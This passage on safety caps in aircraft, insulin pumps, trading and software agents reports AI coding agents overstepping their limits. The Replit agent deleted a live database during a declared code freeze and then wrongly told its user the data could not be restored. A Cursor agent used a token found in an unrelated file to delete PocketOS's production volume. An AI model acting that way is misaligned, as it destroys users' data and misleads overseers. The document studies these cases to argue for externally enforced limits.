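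As in separation monitoring, a larger margin absorbs only errors of a known size, so it doesn't help with a new radio mast missing from the map. The system still has a much easier task than a car looking for pedestrians, because it never has to decide what an object is. Mountains don't move, so surveyors can measure them and engineers can check the map long before the flight. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog, so a conscious pilot can intervene if the map or the position is wrong.

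### Neural networks at the controls of the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 the US military's research agency DARPA and the Air Force began using it to test learned controllers in the air. The controllers had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

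Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that learned controllers beat human pilots in all five fights in the programme's early simulations. Their training did not yet include safety rules, such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Ignoring these rules gives a controller an advantage in a simulator, where no real aircraft can be damaged.

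The team then added several layers of protection. Programmers wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and put fail-safes in place, according to Breaking Defense. DVIDS, the US military's media service, says safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. In Simplex terms, the safety pilots were both the decision module and the safety controller, since they had to notice the danger and then fly the aircraft out of it. The team also limited the task at first, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks later, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

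The AI's main weakness was that the real aircraft did not behave quite like the simulated one. DARPA (2023) reported some differences after the first flights and said they were to be expected. A safety pilot judges the aircraft's actual motion, so this protection doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate.

However, people are slow to notice danger and react. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds, and a pilot would need much of that time to recognise the danger and reach for the controls. At such speeds, a rule that ends the attack at a fixed distance is more useful than a vigilant pilot, but an automatic rule has to measure the distance to the other aircraft correctly.

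The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and according to a DARPA video, the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight. This is a good result but weak statistical evidence. Even 21 flights without a breach would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a breach in about one flight in eight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Nobody could have verified each new version from flight experience alone, which is a reason to keep an independent way to disengage the AI.

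### MCAS: one sensor and a growing authority

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. In a few unusual conditions, such as approaching a stall, this made the control column lighter to pull than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It acted only when the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high.

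MCAS tilted the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots control the nose mainly by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the *elevator*, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator can no longer counter it.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport-safety investigators, Boeing first set the software's *authority limit* at 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development, after flight tests showed that low-speed flight needed more movement.

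The limit applied to each activation. MCAS reset when a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up and then released them. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS could add another 2.5 degrees. Two activations without correction were enough to reach the stop. At the system's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, this could happen about 21 seconds after the first movement if the pilot only tapped the switch in between.

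Even the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have allowed full nose-down movement after seven uncorrected activations. A limit that resets while the false reading continues sets how quickly the error builds up, but it doesn't bound the total. The pilot's natural response, using the trim switches, reset the limit and allowed MCAS to activate again. Without that input, MCAS would have stopped after its first activation.

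Boeing removed another protection to make MCAS work. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric command that is moving the stabiliser nose-down. MCAS is meant to act while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-out whenever MCAS was active.

### Why the safety analysis missed it

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload. It expected pilots to respond within three seconds, first by pulling the column and then by using trim to remove the force on it. MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.81 degrees in that time.

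Boeing's simulator tests covered an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees but not one of 2.5 degrees. They also left out repeated activation, the false sensor reading and the alarms it would set off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement. KNKT also found that Boeing had not updated its safety assessment of the stabiliser after raising the limit, so the regulator's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

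The classification determined how reliable the sensor had to be. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed about once per million hours in the 737 MAX fleet. The estimate is rough because the fleet had flown only about 500,000 hours. If it is right, a single sensor met the limit for a major failure but failed ten times too often to meet the limit for a hazardous one.

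Boeing's important mistake was therefore about the severity of a sensor failure, because it misjudged what MCAS and an ordinary crew would do after one. It had reason to expect that sensors would sometimes fail, since such failures had caused most of the 25 stall warnings that the 737 fleet recorded during or shortly after take-off over 17 years.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. After 12 activations, the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain's written report mentioned some of the warnings but not the stabiliser.

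The next morning, the same aircraft left Jakarta with 189 people on board. A stall warning shook the captain's column from lift-off, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Every 737 MAX should have had a working alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not.

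MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps. It stopped after they extended the flaps again, and resumed when they retracted them a second time. The captain then countered 21 activations in a little over five minutes by trimming the nose back up after each. He handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches more briefly. The table shows the last four complete activations, in local time. The trim reading, which the captain had kept at around 5, falls as the stabiliser moves nose-down.

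| Start of activation | Length (s) | First officer's nose-up trim afterwards (s) | Lowest trim reading | Pull on the column (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 | 1 | 3.4 | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 | 5 | 2.9 | 289 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 | 365 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 414 |

The pull on the column eventually reached 458 newtons, though the regulations allow at most 334, and only for a short time. The aircraft was then descending at more than 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) a minute, and it hit the sea seconds after another activation began.

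The US aviation regulator, the FAA, first responded by telling pilots which procedure to follow. Machinery engineers rank such instructions last among safety measures. On 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

### The 2020 changes

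The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. FAA (2020) lists the changes. Some make a false reading less likely to reach MCAS, and others limit what MCAS can do if one does.

The software now compares both sensors, which is the main improvement in sensing. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. This would have caught the 21-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft. The software also takes the middle of three values (the two current readings and its own previous result), so that one rapidly fluctuating sensor has little effect. The disagreement alert now works on every aircraft.

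The first new limit allows MCAS to activate only once in each period of high angle of attack. Using the trim switches no longer resets MCAS, and the total nose-down movement in that period cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. MCAS can act again only after the angle-of-attack reading falls well below the threshold.

A faulty sensor's reading could still swing up and down and activate MCAS repeatedly. The second limit covers this case. The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set value, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the value so that the pilot can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

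Boeing also made each of the two flight computers check the other's commands to the stabiliser. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the software blocks the faulty computer. By then the stabiliser has moved about 0.27 degrees. Simulator tests for certification revealed the computer fault that prompted this check, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), in which an independent panel lists the fault among its action items. Both computers use the same sensor data for this comparison, so it doesn't detect a false reading.

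The changes differ most clearly if both sensors go wrong together, for example because one repair shop made the same mistake on each.

| Change | Effect if both sensors give the same false high reading |
|---|---|
| Comparing the two sensors | none, because they agree |
| Taking the middle value | none |
| Comparing the two computers' commands | none, because both use the same data |
| One activation per period of high angle of attack | total movement stays within 2.5 degrees |
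| Limit on total movement | the pilot can still hold level flight with the column |

The limits matter even when only one sensor fails. If the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, MCAS keeps running on the other sensor, with no second reading to check it against. The FAA accepted this partly because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and partly because any false activation would be limited to a single movement.

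The limits still rely on an internal measurement, the position of the stabiliser. The reference position also resets after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, so a false reading that recurred every ten minutes could start from a new reference each time. This weakness seems minor, because MCAS now also moves the stabiliser back when the reading falls, and the pilot has several minutes to correct anything that remains.

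Boeing could limit MCAS this tightly without losing much performance. The software only has to make the column feel heavier in conditions that airliners rarely enter, and tests showed that the aircraft's stall behaviour meets the regulations with MCAS switched off. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the earlier directive, which had relied on pilots to follow a procedure. A similar authority limit would not suit Auto GCAS, which has to use a full roll and a hard pull-up to save a pilot who is doing nothing. To guard against a false reading, Auto GCAS has to rely on accurate position data, a checked map and the pilot's override, but an unconscious pilot cannot use the override.

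## Insulin pumps that cap the dose when the glucose sensor may be wrong

Like MCAS, an automated insulin pump acts on a sensor that can be wrong, and it can repeat a small action until the total becomes dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. *Automated insulin delivery* lets software choose part of the dose. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and the pump infuses it. Approved systems adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the overview *Closed-loop therapy*. The pump delivers a slow background flow, the *basal rate*, and can add a larger single dose, a *bolus*. Most systems still rely on the user to enter meals and take a bolus for them.

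### Why too much insulin is the more urgent danger

The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, note that severe low glucose can kill within six hours. High glucose mostly causes slow damage to the blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves. But too little insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so a pump can't keep the patient safe just by withholding insulin.

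A pump also can't remove insulin once it has been delivered. The effect peaks about an hour after delivery, so an algorithm that detects a mistake after half an hour can only withhold further insulin. The person has to eat or drink sugar to counter the insulin already in the body.

### How glucose sensors go wrong

Sleeping on a glucose sensor squeezes blood out of the surrounding tissue, which usually makes the sensor read too low. A sensor near the end of its life can give erratic values. Some drugs also interfere with the measurement. Hydroxyurea, a treatment for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, makes certain sensors read too high, and a pump that doses from those readings will give too much insulin.

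Manufacturing faults can have the same effect. In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor because a small number read too high, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The FDA listed two injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned customers about sensors that read too low. By 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

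Neither notice gives the number of faulty sensors in use, so the counts don't show which error is more dangerous per sensor. The second recall does show that capping the dose isn't enough, because a false low reading can lead people to skip insulin or eat too much, and a cap prevents neither.

### A false reading of 320

In this example, which is not dosing advice, a person's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 320. The target is 100, and each unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The algorithm calculates a dose of (320 − 100) / 50 = 4.4 units, but the correct dose is 0.4.

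| | No cap | Cap of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dose given | 4.4 units | 1 unit |
| Result if true glucose is 120 | enough insulin for a fall of 220 | falls to about 70 |
| Result if true glucose is 320 | falls to about 100 | falls to about 270 |

Glucose can't fall by 220 from 120. Without sugar, the person's glucose would become dangerously low well before the insulin finished acting. With the cap, it ends up at the bottom of the target range.

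The last row shows that when the reading is right, the capped dose leaves the person far above the range. If the pump may give one such dose an hour, it needs five doses to deliver 4.4 units, and the last comes four hours after the first.

Whether the cap is safe also depends on the person's starting glucose. At a true glucose of 80, the same single unit would bring them down to 30. Under the formal condition, a 1-unit cap is harmless only if the set *W* excludes people whose glucose is already low. A false high reading hides their low glucose and keeps the system's low-glucose alarm from sounding.

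### The caps in OpenAPS

OpenAPS is an open-source project whose users build their own automated systems from existing pumps and sensors. To keep errors correctable by the user, the original algorithm in its reference design, oref0, is not allowed to deliver insulin faster than fast-acting carbohydrates can easily counteract. This limit works for any fault in the software or the sensor, but it depends on someone noticing the symptoms and eating, which is less reliable at night.

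Oref0 can't give boluses. It can only change the basal rate for a limited time. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they will give one, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount of insulin. If a bug sends the same basal rate ten times, the rate stays the same and lasts only a little longer.

OpenAPS caps that rate at the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest rate in the person's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment. *OpenAPS Main Settings*, part of the documentation for the related app iAPS, gives the example of a man whose scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour in the morning and peaks at 2 in the evening. Under the OpenAPS rule, three times his highest rate is 6 units an hour and four times his morning rate is 4, so his morning cap is 4 units an hour, or the pump's own maximum if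 that is lower.

OpenAPS also caps *insulin on board*, the insulin from the pump that is still active in the body. It counts this insulin relative to the normal schedule and sets the default limit for automatic additions to zero. With that setting, the system can withhold insulin when glucose is heading too low and later replace what it withheld, but it adds nothing extra for a high reading. A false reading of 320 therefore does very little harm, but the system also doesn't correct a real 320 automatically. Users who want automatic corrections have to raise the limit and accept some risk of getting extra insulin because of a false reading.

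### Commands that expire

Oref0 normally sets each rate change to last 30 minutes. If the controller crashes or loses its link to the pump, the change expires and the pump returns to its preset schedule.

Suppose the man in the iAPS example gets a mistaken command for 4 units an hour, and the link then fails. He receives 3 units an hour more than scheduled, or 1.5 extra units by the time the command expires. If his glucose also falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin lowers it by 75 mg/dL, a drop he can treat with sugar. Without an expiry time, the command would have given him 24 extra units over an eight-hour night.

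Letting a command expire protects the patient if the controller is lost, but not if the sensor is wrong. A working controller that keeps receiving a false reading of 320 will renew its command every few minutes.

The preset schedule is a better safe state than no insulin, as a November 2026 recall showed. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detected a blockage and suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. The protective stop itself caused the harm, as it can on a humanoid. Restarting automatically after 30 minutes would carry its own risk, because a real blockage can trap insulin in the tube and release it all at once when it clears.

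A newer OpenAPS algorithm, oref1, does give small boluses. Before each one, it sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range even if the person absorbs no more of their meal. It gives the bolus only after confirming that the pump has accepted this command, so if the link then fails, the pump is already withholding insulin. The calculation still relies on the glucose reading, so a false reading of 320 can make the period of zero delivery too short.

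### Single doses and totals

A cap on each dose does little to limit the total if the system can give another dose five minutes later. In the 320 example, a 1-unit cap applied every five minutes would allow 12 units in an hour. The controller would normally stop sooner, at 4.4 units, because it subtracts insulin on board from its estimate of what the person needs, but this is the same overdose as without a cap.

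AndroidAPS, an open-source app based on the OpenAPS algorithms, limits both the size of each automatic dose and the total insulin on board. According to AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, an automatic small bolus can be no larger than the smallest of three amounts: the basal insulin for a set number of minutes, half the insulin currently required, and the room left under the cap on insulin on board. With a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a setting of 30 minutes, the first amount is 0.5 units. For a reading of 320, the second is 2.2 units, so the app would give 0.5 units at a time. A 3-unit cap on insulin on board would allow six of these doses, enough to lower glucose by 150, while a 1-unit cap would allow only two.

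A cap on insulin on board limits only the insulin active at one time. If insulin wears off evenly over four hours, a controller that keeps 1 unit on board can add about half a unit an hour for as long as the false reading lasts. In the example, this lowers glucose by a further 25 mg/dL an hour. The cap therefore leaves time for a finger-prick test, but a sensor that stays wrong all night can still cause harm.

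The total also has to be correct. The pump calculates it from its own delivery record, which omits anything the person injects by hand. The manual for Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, in a copy on Libble, warns that its automatic mode may deliver too much insulin after an injection by syringe or pen. Oref1 checks the pump's treatment history and reservoir level before each bolus, which detects doses from a second controller but not from a syringe.

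In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) adjust the cap in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the hours after a meal. This reduces the drawbacks of a single low cap. But the cap then depends on accurate meal information, so someone who announces dinner and doesn't eat it could have the wrong limit.

### An approved commercial system

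Tandem's Control-IQ first raises the basal rate. If that rate is at its maximum and the software still predicts glucose above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), it gives a correction bolus, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control-IQ supplement*. The bolus is 60% of the calculated dose. According to Tandem's quick guide (copy on Manuals.plus, 2024), the pump gives no automatic correction within 60 minutes of another bolus.

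The 60-minute gap needs only a clock and the pump's own record, so it holds whatever the sensor reads. The 60% rule makes ordinary errors milder, but the dose it allows grows with the error, so only a fixed maximum can limit the dose when the error is large. Control-IQ aims for 110 mg/dL, so for a reading and prediction of 320 the full dose in the example would be 4.2 units, and 60% of it is about 2.5. If nothing else reduced the dose, that would be enough to lower glucose by 126 mg/dL, which is still dangerous for somebody at 120.

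### Learned dosing controllers

Researchers have tested a few neural-network controllers on people, mostly as faster copies of existing algorithms. AIDANET, from the University of Virginia, replaces a conventional algorithm with a very small network. In the trial *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used AIDANET for one week and their usual treatment for another. Their glucose was in the target range 66.4% of the time with AIDANET and 63.3% with their usual treatment, and below the range 1.6% and 0.9% of the time, respectively. There were no serious adverse events. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's.

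Testing six people for a week is far too little to reveal a rare overdose. A network that copies a known algorithm is easier to trust than one that learned its own strategy, because engineers can compare each of its doses with the algorithm's. The University of Virginia has moved on to a component trained by reinforcement learning. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes it as working without input from the user. The registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a plan to enroll 16 adults and finish in July 2025.

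Most other learned controllers have treated only simulated patients. Huang and colleagues' controller, which rejects any dose it predicts will take glucose below 54 mg/dL, kept simulated adults in range 72.5% of the time. But the prediction comes from a learned model that reads the same sensor, so a false reading of 320 can cause errors in both the controller and its limiter. The controller's fixed limit of 5 units a minute is more than the entire overdose in the example, so it offers no real protection.

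*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) adds rule-based hard limits to a similar forecast. The simulated test environment in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum bolus for each patient and blocks a second bolus within 60 minutes of the first, and neither limit requires a forecast.

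### Why each person needs a different cap

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that applies the same cap to every patient. The controller plans doses with a learned world model of the patient's glucose. A fixed rule then limits each five-minute dose to 3 units and its change from the previous dose to 0.75 units. The rule altered every dose the planner proposed, by 1.7 units on average. It therefore played a large part in setting the doses, which is the situation the Bureau of Indian Standards warns about with safety cages.

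The ten simulated patients spent an average of 3.8% of the time below the target range, which meets the usual goal of less than 4%, but the most affected fifth spent 11%. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, the 11% rose to 37.4%, although every dose stayed within the cap. Patients who were more sensitive to insulin were at greatest risk because the same 3 units lowered their glucose much further.

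The cap was also loose. Patients used about 46 units a day on average, and the rule would have allowed that much in under an hour and a half. In simulation, when Zhang and colleagues set the limits according to each patient's insulin sensitivity and risk, average time below range fell to 3.2%, and time in range rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.4%.

Real patients vary even more. Tandem's newer Control-IQ+ accepts people who need from 5 to 200 units of insulin a day, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*. One unit is a fifth of a day's insulin for someone at the bottom of that range and a two-hundredth for someone at the top. Users must enter their weight and total daily insulin before they start, according to a copy of the FDA summary of the system on Innolitics.

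AndroidAPS sets hard limits by type of patient, which the user's own settings cannot exceed.

| Type of patient | Highest basal rate (units/hour) | Most insulin on board (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 3 |
| Teenager | 5 | 7 |
| Adult | 10 | 12 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 40 |

The adult limit of 12 units could lower glucose by 600 mg/dL in the example, so these values mainly catch large mistakes, such as typing 50 instead of 5. Protection against a false reading requires a much lower personal setting. That setting needs regular review because growth, illness and exercise change a person's response to insulin, and a cap that was safe may become too high within months.

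## Software agents: permissions, spending caps and undo

An insulin pump has one main way to overtreat its user, so designers can cap the danger in units of insulin. But a *software agent*, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, may be able to do hundreds of different things. It acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other programs, such as running a database command or sending an email. It can also misjudge its situation, for example by mistaking a company's live database for a test copy. A perception-independent limit would keep the damage tolerable even when the agent makes such a mistake.

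### What could play the part of force

Force and pressure are a fair measure of the harm from blunt contact with a robot arm. No single quantity is a fair measure of the harm from tool calls, but several measure part of it.

| What to cap | What can enforce the cap | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent per hour | bank or payment service | damage that costs nothing to cause |
| Records changed or deleted | database | loss of one vital record |
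| Messages sent | mail server | one message that contains a secret |
| Machines and accounts within reach | network and login system | anything done within reach |
| Actions that nobody can undo | storage service | disruption until someone restores the data |

Caps on money, records and messages need only a counter, which works regardless of what the agent is trying to do. This makes them similar to a speed cap that relies on a robot's internal sensing.

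A cap has to count effects, such as deleted files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged deletion by the coding agent Claude Code, at about 466 files a second. A cap of 100 files in any one minute would have allowed at most 200 deletions in that time. A cap on commands would let through a single command that deletes a whole folder. The cap on files would also slow legitimate work, since an agent would need about eight hours to clear 48,000 unwanted files.

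### Replit and the database that looked empty

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, some database queries had returned nothing, and the agent responded with destructive commands. It apparently took the empty results to mean that the database was empty.

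The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to what produced its earlier output.

The mistake could do so much damage because Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, and the agent could write to it directly. Lemkin had not realised the database was shared. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze.

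The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Its mistake did not affect the backup, but a more trusting user might not have tried to restore the data.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better backups and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, says the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. If an empty query result now leads the agent to run a destructive command, it can still wreck the development database, but the command doesn't reach the customers' data.

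The agent can still change the live database in one indirect way. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's structural changes, including deleted columns, to that database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection at this step depends on the user reading the warning.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

Nine months later an agent made a similar mistake on a system that did separate test from live data. PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

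The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a *token*, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, but when asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

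The deletion took nine seconds and a single call, so a limit on the number of calls would not have prevented it. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no booking records for the customers at their counters.

Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, as both companies confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway says that it keeps separate disaster backups off site, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

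Crane says every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have made the agent's guess correct. But Crane's complaint is partly justified, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists for a company's own scripts is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses.

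Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the same request from a program deleted the volume at once. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs and announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

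### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the PocketOS case one call did all the damage. At the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, millions of small orders added up to a loss of more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Its software involved no learning. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure through several years:

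1. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
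4. On 1 August, 212 customer orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

The router kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

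While trying to find the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

### Why the pre-trade limits did not stop it

The SEC, the US securities regulator, had adopted a rule against such errors in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if

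- it would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold in total
- its price or size is outside appropriate bounds, alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order.

These checks would work regardless of why the router sent an order. But the rule only requires brokers to build them. The SEC found that none of Knight's several controls could stop the router.

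| Knight's control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected it to an automatic stop |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | it sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | it did not cover orders received before the market opened |
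| 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg before trading began | staff did not generally read them |

Automatically enforcing the $2 million limit could have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop would have triggered in roughly the first second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position.

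This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the counter is up to date. Knight's position limits did not count orders that had left the firm but not yet led to a trade. If confirmations took two seconds to return, the router could have added another $5 million before they arrived. A pre-trade limit therefore has to count each order as it leaves.

A fixed dollar limit on the whole firm would also have had to be far higher than $2 million, because Knight did a lot of legitimate trading. The SEC mentions a more suitable control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If customers ask for 10,000 shares, the router may buy no more than 10,000. This cap needs only two counters and adds almost no burden to a working router.

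The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among the failings it finds.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Lemkin's freeze and the rules against destructive commands that Crane had written for Cursor were both instructions to a model. A model usually follows its instructions, but nothing forces it to. Crane concludes that the systems the agent calls must enforce the limits.

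*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. An agent that manages web addresses gets a token that can change only web addresses. If it asks the cloud provider to delete a volume, the provider refuses without having to judge whether the deletion is sensible. Separate test and live systems apply the same idea to data if the agent has credentials only for the test system. PocketOS had separate systems, but the token the agent used worked on both.

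The drawback of limiting permissions is that somebody has to grant access when the agent needs it. If the live database fails at three in the morning, an agent without permission to change it can't repair it, so a company may have to wake an engineer.

*Delayed deletion* lets the agent delete data but keeps the deletion reversible for a while. It helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A company would discover a missing reservations database within minutes, but might not miss an archive of old invoices until the next audit, long after 48 hours. Legitimate deletions also take longer, which can be a problem when a customer has a legal right to have data erased. The delay can also confuse users. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer saw volumes still listed during the waiting period, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them.

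An undo mechanism has to be independent of what it protects. Backups inside the deleted volume were of little use to PocketOS, just as two robot sensors on one power supply can fail together. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a developer named Grigorev responded when a Claude Code agent deleted his course platform's database. He left the agent as it was, but made more backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them, and switched on deletion protection at his cloud provider.

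Many actions can't be undone. A supplier may refuse to return a payment, and a stranger who has read an email still knows what it said. For these actions, a *hard quota* such as $50 per purchase and $200 per day is more useful. The quota needs a daily total because small purchases add up. Insulin pumps need a cap on total insulin for the same reason. The quota also has to cover the whole account, because an agent that can start a thousand copies of itself, each with $200 a day, can spend $200,000 a day. Rule 15c3-5 likewise sets its thresholds "in the aggregate".

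### Rules checked at every tool call

Fixed permissions suit an agent that does one job. But a general assistant may need to read email for one task and book a flight for the next, and permissions that cover both give it more access than either task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a separate policy for each task and checks every tool call against it.

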